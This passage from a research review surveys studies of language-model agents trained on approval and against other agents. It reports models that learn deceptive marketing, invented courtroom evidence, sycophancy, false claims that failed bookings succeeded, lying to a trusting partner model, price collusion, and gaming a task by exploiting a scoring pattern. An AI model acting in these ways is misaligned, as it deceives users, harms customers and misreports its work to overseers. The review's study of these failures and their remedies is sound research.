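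In the investment-fund experiments, however, models often continued a predecessor's mistakes when its record appeared as their own past conduct. This result and the findings on standing instructions suggest that old text influences an agent most when the software presents it as the agent's own history or as instructions to the agent. Mawer's agents, by contrast, encountered the shortcut as somebody else's code. A direct comparison would put the same shortcut in a file, in the agent's notes and in its record of past actions.

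### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and tens of thousands of them interacted on it at its peak. According to Infobae, Nguyen got the idea for the overwork study from a post about Moltbook, where some agents had mentioned Marxism and received wide support from others.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) sorted Moltbook posts by theme. The largest group, 32,759 posts or about 31 percent, dealt with consciousness and identity. Some agents wrote about the "void between sessions" and about reconstructing who they were from stored files. Another 22 percent of posts were about building and repairing software, including ways for agents to preserve their memories. These figures describe what agents wrote. Neither they nor support for a post shows that reading it changed anyone. To measure influence, a study would have to compare agents that read such posts with similar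 agents that did not.

That comparison matters because models can arrive at the same themes independently. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the texts that spread best in their experiments were often about consciousness and persistence. They then had the model that wrote those texts produce new ones, with no rounds of selection. The theme appeared in 96 percent of the new texts and 99 percent of the successful ones. When they removed wording from the request that might have suggested the theme, the figure for new texts fell to 53 percent, which is still high for texts that no agent had passed on. A shared preoccupation on Moltbook could likewise come from similar training and instructions.

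Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook to test whether their ideas could spread on such a network. The methods that had worked in private conversations failed there. Agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and the agents that did adopt an idea wrote diluted versions that converted no others. The researchers had moderate success only when they combined persuasion with a program that rewrote an agent's standing instructions, which doesn't require changing the agent's mind. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

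## Evidence from training on customers', voters' and users' approval

An operator can remove a saved note's influence by deleting the file, but training changes the model itself. Companies have commercial reasons to train models on users' approval, since ratings cost almost nothing to collect and satisfied customers tend to come back. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how such training affects a model's honesty.

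### Training on the winning message

El and Zou gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, three tasks: a sales pitch for an Amazon product, a campaign speech for a congressional candidate, and a social media post about a news story. They told the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or users read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In winner-only training, the researchers trained the model only on the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. In training with reasons, the model also learned to predict each audience member's thoughts.

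On 1,024 new items per task, simulated audiences generally preferred the trained models' messages to the untrained models'. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5 percent of contests after training with reasons. GPT-4o then judged how many messages had particular faults:

| Fault | Model | Untrained | Winner-only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
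| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Unsupported figures in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Unsupported figures in social posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
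| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The large percentage increases reflect small absolute changes. Winner-only training raised misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches by 57 percent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. A difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in four. The 189 percent rise in unsupported figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to attribute to chance. But unsupported figures fell by 29 percent in Llama's posts, even though audiences liked the posts slightly better than before.

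El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales increase came from winner-only training, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise came from training with reasons.

Dishonesty also can't explain most of the extra sales, at least if GPT-4o caught most of the misleading pitches. After training with reasons, Llama's win rate was 5.9 percentage points above an even split, while its share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if all the additional misleading pitches had turned losses into wins, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points.

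El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare the trained and untrained Llama's pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). The researchers treated all 925 choices as independent, although the same people and products recur, so their statistics overstate the result's certainty. It is still decent evidence that pitches that please simulated customers also please real ones. At a rate of 2.6 percent, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading, so the result isn't evidence that people like being misled.

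### The simulated audience and the judge

The audience was GPT-4o mini playing fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. These customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check a claim against the product or return a purchase if the claim was false. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabrication. They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose. But unsupported figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, so some of the harm depends on the audience.

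The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of uncertainty. It counted a message as disinformation if the message contained numbers that were not in the source, so it could flag a true number from elsewhere and miss a false statement without numbers. People checked twenty examples of each fault and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but twenty examples can't rule out a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which would be enough to produce every misleading pitch that GPT-4o found in the untrained Qwen's work.

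El and Zou also did not train a copy of each model on randomly chosen messages. Comparing the models with these copies would have separated the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training of any kind.

### How approval spreads a fault that nobody wants

Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's pitches are misleading, and a misleading pitch beats an honest one with probability *q*. If the model writes two pitches and the audience picks one, the share of winners that mislead is

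p² + 2p(1 − p)q

With *p* at 2 percent and *q* at 60 percent, this comes to about 2.4 percent. A model that learns to write like the winners will therefore mislead slightly more often than before, even if neither the model nor the customers have a preference for deception. The misleading pitches might win because they are more specific. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model didn't mention a watch case's material, while the model trained with reasons called it "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description did not support.

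Picking the better of two messages can at most double the share of messages with a given fault, but unsupported figures in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. Qwen may have learned a general habit of adding vivid detail, though the counts are so small that chance could explain the increase beyond doubling.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the more usual way of training on approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model trains to score well with the reward model without moving too far from where it began. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they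 add up to one. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the untrained model's agreeing answers and M₀ the average among its correcting answers. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M₁/M₀

If a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and M₁/M₀ is 1.5, training raises that rate to about 27 percent. A ratio of 4 raises it to 50 percent. If the untrained model never agrees with a false belief, the rate stays at zero. A trait spreads by the same arithmetic when people copy its carriers more often, except that here the variants are answers from one model.

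Shapira and colleagues also show that training can favour sycophancy even when correct answers score higher on average. When training optimises heavily for reward, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Lighter training on the same reward can still favour honesty.

### Whether the change reaches beyond the trained task

El and Zou's models partly pass the first test of a changed preference, that the change remains once the pressure is gone. The models wrote the test messages after training had ended, under instructions that mentioned no rival, and most of the faults were still more common than before training. But the instructions still asked them to appeal to customers, voters or social media users, so the cue to act as a salesman was present. There is no evidence either way on the second test, whether the change appears in different kinds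 of situations, because El and Zou measured only new items of the trained task. They could have asked the sales-trained model to summarise a news story or report its own mistakes.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played a juror who reported the probability of a conviction after each of three rounds, and the prosecutors were rewarded mainly for raising that probability. With a juror who started at 10 percent, the smaller model raised the probability by an average of 49 points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

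The trained prosecutors also made up more facts when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, although nobody had trained them on either task. This is better evidence of a changed effective preference than El and Zou's, but all three tasks reward persuasion, so the models might still be honest when they don't have to persuade anyone.

Some of the inventions may reflect lost knowledge more than a preference for lying. Wei and colleagues gave the models invented claims and asked whether each was true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as inventions, but further training made the models worse at recognising any given set. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial, though a model playing a prosecutor might say a claim is true to stay in role.

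Evidence from settings other than persuasion is weaker. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on simulated shoppers' immediate satisfaction and then gave it general tests. On one set of tests, its average score for avoiding made-up answers hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.43, and its sycophancy score rose only from 0.685 to 0.700.

### From simulated users to real ones

In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A booking assistant learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2 percent of users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints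 about their character and behaved properly with the rest. The harmful behavior often carried over to other settings, but standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect it.

Either a single preference for the user's approval or two separately learned habits would explain why the chatbot gave good advice to some users and bad advice to others. Testing the chatbot on a new kind of user, such as someone who approves only of blunt criticism, could help distinguish the two. If the chatbot worked out what this user liked and supplied it, a preference for approval would be the better explanation. When the trained models wrote out their reasoning, they nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice.

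Williams and colleagues had designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study couldn't show how common such users are. Two later cases involved real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. They added it to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a low weight in one version and a higher weight in another. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the low weight and 28 percent with the higher one. Only about 0.1 percent of messages normally get a heart, so the larger increase is roughly one extra heart per 3,600 messages.

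The trained models' tone became more positive and bubbly. Their helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and their safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. When the training was too strong, the model kept ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they finish a friendly conversation, so the model may have learned to imitate how those conversations end.

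In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

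Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users' reactions were positive. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor check on training that rewards the model for being liked, since both can miss the same fault.

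OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The sycophancy had appeared across separate conversations, as expected from a change in the weights. But OpenAI says the new instructions mitigated much of the harm, so the behaviour probably depended partly on context. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Many users remained attached to GPT-4o and later protested against its retirement.

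### Remedies and what they cost

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the training itself by subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common. Of all the models that meet this condition, the one trained this way is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But the penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had, and applying it requires someone who can recognise when a user's belief is false.

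Liang and colleagues changed when customers give their ratings. In their method, a simulated customer decides whether to buy, learns whether the product meets the stated need, and only then rates the chatbot. They compared this with ordinary training in a study of 200 people:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
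| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing and 1 if they buy the cheapest suitable product. The remedy reduced immediate satisfaction by only 0.05 points and made customers much better off. A shop might still lose sales when its chatbot tells customers that nothing in stock is suitable. The method works best when the outcome is soon clear, as with a television's resolution. Simulating what voters will think of a campaign speech years later would be much harder.

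Wei and colleagues measured the cost in persuasiveness directly. Telling their models which tactics were acceptable, or first training them on honest examples, reduced misconduct at the start, but much of the benefit wore off as the models trained for persuasion. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them nearly perfect at recognising it and hardly changed how often they used misaligned tactics. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of misconduct worked better:

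| Reward | Types of misconduct per trial | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | Up more than 25% | Up about 76% and 132% |
| Persuasion with penalty | Down 57% and 55% | Up 27% and 26% |
| Persuasion with penalty, after honest examples from GPT-5.4 mini | Down 72% and 61% | Up 31% and 49% |

Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the smaller model and the second for the larger. The comparison is rough because the training with penalties lasted longer and used more detailed instructions. The penalty reduced distortion, the kind of fault El and Zou found, less than it reduced coercion.

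The figures may also overstate how well the penalty works, because the same model imposed it during training and measured the misconduct afterwards. A prosecutor could have learned to avoid only the misconduct that this model detects. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful. Their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

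A penalised model still became more persuasive, but much less so than one trained on persuasion alone. A company that uses the penalty would therefore lose some of its advantage to rivals that don't, unless somebody, such as the provider of the training service, imposes the same limit on all of them. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, but let them train the model to write sales pitches and social media posts.

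## Evidence from training against other learning agents

El and Zou trained sales models on the choices of simulated customers, who did not learn and so judged every pitch by the same standards. A rival agent may also be training, in which case what one agent learns changes the rewards the other can get.

### Why two learners end up defecting

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*. The agent's expected reward is

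V = 1 − p + 4q − pq

If an agent cooperates slightly more often, its own reward changes at a rate of −(1 + q) and its partner's at a rate of 4 − q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. The agent's own rate is negative whatever the partner does. Naive multi-agent reinforcement learning updates each agent using only its own rate, so training steadily reduces cooperation on both sides. But the two rates sum to 3 − 2q, which is always positive. If each agent trained on the sum of both rewards, both would learn to cooperate under the same algorithm.

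Playing many rounds encourages cooperation only if the partner retaliates against defection. A policy that cooperates only with cooperators makes defection unprofitable, but at first it earns less than constant defection because the partner has not yet learned to respond to it. It benefits later, as training makes the partner more cooperative, but naive training does not credit the agent for that change.

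Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trace this problem back to small neural networks. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites reported in 1996 that such networks tended to end up always defecting. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues found the same with methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it collects, the kind developers now use on language models. They also proposed a remedy in which each agent's update includes a model of how the other agent learns. Agents trained this way learned *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. However, the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights, so the method is impractical for a model with billions of them.

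Those networks were trained from scratch. Language models have already learned from a lot of text about fairness, and developers have trained them to be considerate, so they might have resisted the drift.

### Three games with language models

Piche and colleagues tested small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families using *self-play*, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The models' training data probably included descriptions of the game, so the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

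In another game, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents can see these values. Each agent requests a number of hats, books and balls, and if the requests for an item exceed the supply, the agents split it in proportion to their requests.

The last game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages about their hands and then ask for coins. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 over many rounds. If the agent with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets 100, and each averages 50 because each has the winning hand about half the time.

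Every model family ended in greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first scored above the mutual-defection payoff, then drifted towards it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to it. A selfish player has reason to defect in a round it knows is the last, but the researchers found no difference when they varied the length of the games at random, so a known ending probably does not explain the result.

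In the coin game, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins, so anyone who checked only their messages would have missed the change.

The same kind of training taught an agent to lie when its partner accepted false claims. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to play the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they ran at low reasoning effort and did not train. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that the coins were worth more to it and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one example its written reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility of deception. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced the same result after about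 150 steps.

The agent was rewarded for the value of its own coins, whether it trained against copies of itself or against GPT-OSS-120B. It learned to be honest and greedy with its copies, but it learned to lie to GPT-OSS-120B. The agent therefore seems to have learned whatever behavior earned the most reward with each partner, rather than a general preference for lying.

### Training that takes the other learner into account

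*Opponent shaping* is training that takes account of how an agent's own actions change what the other agent learns. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheap version called Advantage Alignment. It relies on an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the agent did after taking the action than it does on average in comparable games. If A is the agent's own advantage and B its partner's, the credit for an action in round t is

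Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (sum over earlier rounds k of γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ)

Here γ is below 1, so older rounds count for less, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training adjusts the policy using the credit instead of the reward, so positive credit makes an action more likely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose the last two rounds went well for the agent, with an advantage of 1 in each. The sum is then 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, so its credit is

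−1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.71 ≈ 1.3

and training makes cooperation more likely. If the last two rounds went badly instead, with an advantage of −1 in each, the sum is −1.71 and the credit is about −3.3. Defecting, with an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for its partner, gets the opposite credit in each case.

An agent that trains this way learns to be generous after good rounds and harsh after bad ones. Its partner therefore earns more in games where the partner treated the agent well, and the partner's own training teaches it to do so more often. After good rounds, the partner's advantage has about 0.77 times the weight of the agent's own, which is above the two thirds needed to make cooperation worthwhile in a single round. After bad ones, the weight is −0.77. The agent's policy develops as if the agent cared about partners who had treated it well and resented the others, although the points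 it earns for each outcome stay the same.

With this method, agents in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 2.96 points a round with one another. Agents trained in the same way but without the added term averaged 1.0, the payoff for constant defection. Each figure comes from three runs. Piche and colleagues ran the method eight times in the coin game, where they also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards:

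| Pairing in the coin game | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive with naive | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards with sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards with naive | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with naive | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training agents on the sum of rewards works best when all of them are trained that way, but it leaves them defenceless against a greedy agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gain less from cooperation but are better protected. When the researchers trained a new naive agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by cheating. The last row of the table suggests that the Advantage Alignment agents learned reciprocity rather than kindness, since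 they took advantage of partners that never retaliated.

The method is also unreliable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be from about 3 to 65 percent. When Piche and colleagues tried the coin game with Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. They had kept the settings that suited Qwen, so Olmo 3 might succeed with different ones. During training, though not afterward, each agent also needs access to the other's advantages, which is easy to arrange in self-play but not between competing companies.

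### Cooperation after ordinary training

A model can become less cooperative without training against a rival. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of published models from seven families after they had learned only to continue text, after they had then trained on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

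Seeing more history lowered cooperation, mostly in the later versions:

| Stage | Change in cooperation when copies saw forty rounds instead of two |
|---|---|
| Text only | −1.2 percentage points |
| Example answers | −8.1 points |
| Preferences or rewards | −10.9 points |

These averages cover the six games with two options. Most of the difference had already appeared after training on example answers, and the further drop could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model stops cooperating after a defection, its partner has a reason to stop too, and neither readily starts again.

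In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with forty rounds visible, the earliest models cooperated about 54 percent of the time, compared with 14 and 10 percent at the later stages. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that training made cooperative models selfish, because the earliest models may have been choosing almost at random rather than preferring to cooperate. Their cooperation rate was close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and it hardly changed when the researchers made cooperation less valuable.

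Another test by Liu and colleagues is more informative about preferences. They told models they were in the final round of a game in which each player can pay into a shared pool, so paying in could bring no future reward. Showing the models records of past play still lowered contributions, by about 16 points for models trained on example answers and 12 points for those trained further. A purely selfish player would ignore the records and pay nothing. The models may have been responding to how others had behaved even though this could no longer benefit them, or they may have been continuing a pattern in the text, as agents did in the investment-fund experiments. The effect varied a great deal between model families.

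In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. Seven copies of a model played a game of fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60 percent before its members shared it equally. If all seven share a pool, a token is worth 1.6 to the group but returns only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents could also join a group that let members pay to reward or punish one another.

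Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its choices. Its agents also earned less, 39.8 tokens a round compared with 46.8 for Llama's, because nearly all of them left it to others to contribute.

Other reasoning models were less extreme. At its medium setting, o3-mini gave about 11 tokens and always gave more than five. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's highest setting come from one run each. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they differ from the others in more ways than how much they reason. The researchers told the models the rules but gave them no goal, so o1-mini may have taken the payoffs as an implicit instruction to earn as much as it could. In one explanation, it wrote that contributing nothing "allows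 me to maximize my own payoff".

Newer models can work out the selfish choice correctly and still not make it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had agents choose between taking a private reward of 0.35 and giving up some reward to discover a danger to another agent. The discovery was worth 1 to the team. If the search took 0.10 from the agent's reward, an agent that helped gave up 0.45 in total, so it came out behind unless it received at least 45 percent of the team's benefit. The team's net gain was 0.55 however that benefit was divided.

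Malenfant put 3,015 such decisions to each of five models, and all five could nearly always say which option left them better off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted on that knowledge, never helping when its share was just below the break-even point and always helping when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 percent of the cases where helping left it worse off. Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9 percent, and sometimes explained that it wanted to keep the other agent from an unsafe choice. This gap between the models looks like a difference in effective preferences, and reasoning ability alone does not explain it.

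Fable's helpfulness did not carry over to a fuller version of the same game, in which agents also had to pass on the warning and act on it. When searching for the danger cost 0.15, Fable searched in only 5.6 percent of cases. It may have expected less benefit from helping than in the simpler version, where scripted partners guaranteed that helping would work. A researcher who tested only one version would not have predicted Fable's behaviour in the other.

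Malenfant also let models revise their own instructions to raise the whole team's score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 raised its success rate from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the rate at which it paid to discover dangers fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. Its revised instructions relied on the fact that the option with the highest listed value was always the dangerous one, so it could succeed without the helping that the game was designed to encourage. When Malenfant removed that pattern, the revised instructions succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for the original ones.

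### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Naive learners sometimes learn to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had competing sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method that estimates what each action will eventually earn in each situation. The sellers could not communicate and sought only their own profit, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. Game theorists call this cooperation between the sellers, even though it makes customers pay more.

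Language models can reach the same result without any training on prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They tested two sets of instructions, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each agent saw past prices and wrote plans for its next turn, but did not know that its rival was a computer. Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. Under the set that just repeated the importance of profit, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

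The demand formula in this experiment makes it possible to work out the harm to customers. If each unit costs 1 to make, then:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Units sold by both firms | 94 | 73 |
| Combined profit | 45 | 67 |
| Customers' gain from buying | 72 | 33 |

At the monopoly price, the firms gain about 23 and customers lose about 39. This outcome would count as a success in a test based only on the two agents' joint payoff.

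The agents did not need a new preference to behave this way. When Fish and colleagues returned the experiment to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival cut its own. An agent that wants only profit and expects this retaliation has good reason to keep its price up. The researchers report that the results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related result, in which agents divided the market between them when choosing how much of several goods to supply.

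Whether this happens depends heavily on the market and the algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets every customer. They tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, and 25 had reached competitive prices after ten million periods. Pairs that could learn only from their own profits or rewards typically needed about 600,000 periods to reach those prices, or more than 1,600 years at one price a day. High prices during learning could therefore matter more to customers than the prices the algorithms eventually reach.

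In the same market, language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full record of past prices and set a new price every period. When they worked from summaries and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 periods, copies playing each other moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that authorities must examine how a company deploys an agent, as well as the agent's model and instructions. The result makes it hard to say that a model prefers high prices, since whether it keeps prices high can depend on how it receives information.

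### When the reward itself evolves

In the experiments described so far, agents learned new policies while the scoring rule stayed the same. A seller that learned to keep prices high, for example, was still scored on profit. In some older experiments, the reward that agents learned from could also change.

In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of agents to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. Only winning counted, but a win comes at the end of a long match and gives little indication of which actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, which assigned values to events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. From time to time, the system replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones and slightly altered the copies' values. The agents eventually won more often than strong human players.

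Jane Wang and colleagues, also at DeepMind, used a similar method on social dilemmas that year. In one, agents gathered apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a river. Each agent learned from its own apples plus an internal reward, which a small evolving network calculated from how well the agents in the group were doing. Cooperation developed poorly when agents met at random and evolution selected them by their individual scores. It developed better when a group shared one internal reward and evolution selected that reward by the group's total score, or when cooperative agents played mainly with each other. This agrees with the theorems on which preferences survive, where the outcome also depends on who meets whom.

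An evolved reward can matter more than a learned policy because it also directs what the agent learns next. Suppose evolution gives an agent an internal reward of 0.8 for every point its partner earns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate at which more cooperation changes its reward is then

−(1 + q) + 0.8(4 − q) = 2.2 − 1.8q

which is positive for every *q* from 0 to 1. Naive training, which previously taught the agent to defect, now teaches it to cooperate. If the agent moves to a new game and keeps its internal reward, its training there will still favour its partner. An agent that had merely learned to cooperate under ordinary rewards could lose the habit as soon as it trained somewhere that cooperation did not pay.

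An agent does not necessarily want an evolved reward, for the reason Turner gave about rewards in general, so researchers would still have to observe what the agent chooses. But if selection had changed the reward, that change could keep influencing the agent through later learning, whereas a change of tactics might not last.

### What the agents would do outside the game

The greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained might have learned little more than to answer B, which always meant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They might instead have learned to earn as many points as possible, or to do better than their partners. All of these produce the same moves in the training game.

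Different payoffs would separate these explanations. Suppose that, against a partner that has already moved, A now gives the agent 4 points and its partner 4, while B gives the agent 3 and its partner nothing. An agent that wants points should choose A, and one that wants to beat its partner should choose B. An agent with a habit of answering B would also choose B, but it would still answer B if the researchers swapped the labels. The splitting games already provide evidence against the simplest kind of habit, because agents asked for everything even though the value of the items kept changing.

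Piche and colleagues tested their agents only in the games used to train them, with both old and new partners. Their results show that greedy play can persist with a new partner, but not whether it carries over to a different task. Tasks without points would be a harder test. Researchers could ask an agent to divide credit for a report with a colleague, or to warn another agent about a mistake when the warning takes time. They would need to compare the agent with a copy trained for equally long on a game with no other player, since any further training might make a model less considerate.

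Behavior learned in games can carry over to other situations, as it did with Lu and colleagues' selfish copy of GPT-4o, but they had worked out the selfish moves and trained the model to copy them. An agent that discovers on its own that greed beats a particular rival may learn something narrower, such as when a partner is too trusting to retaliate.
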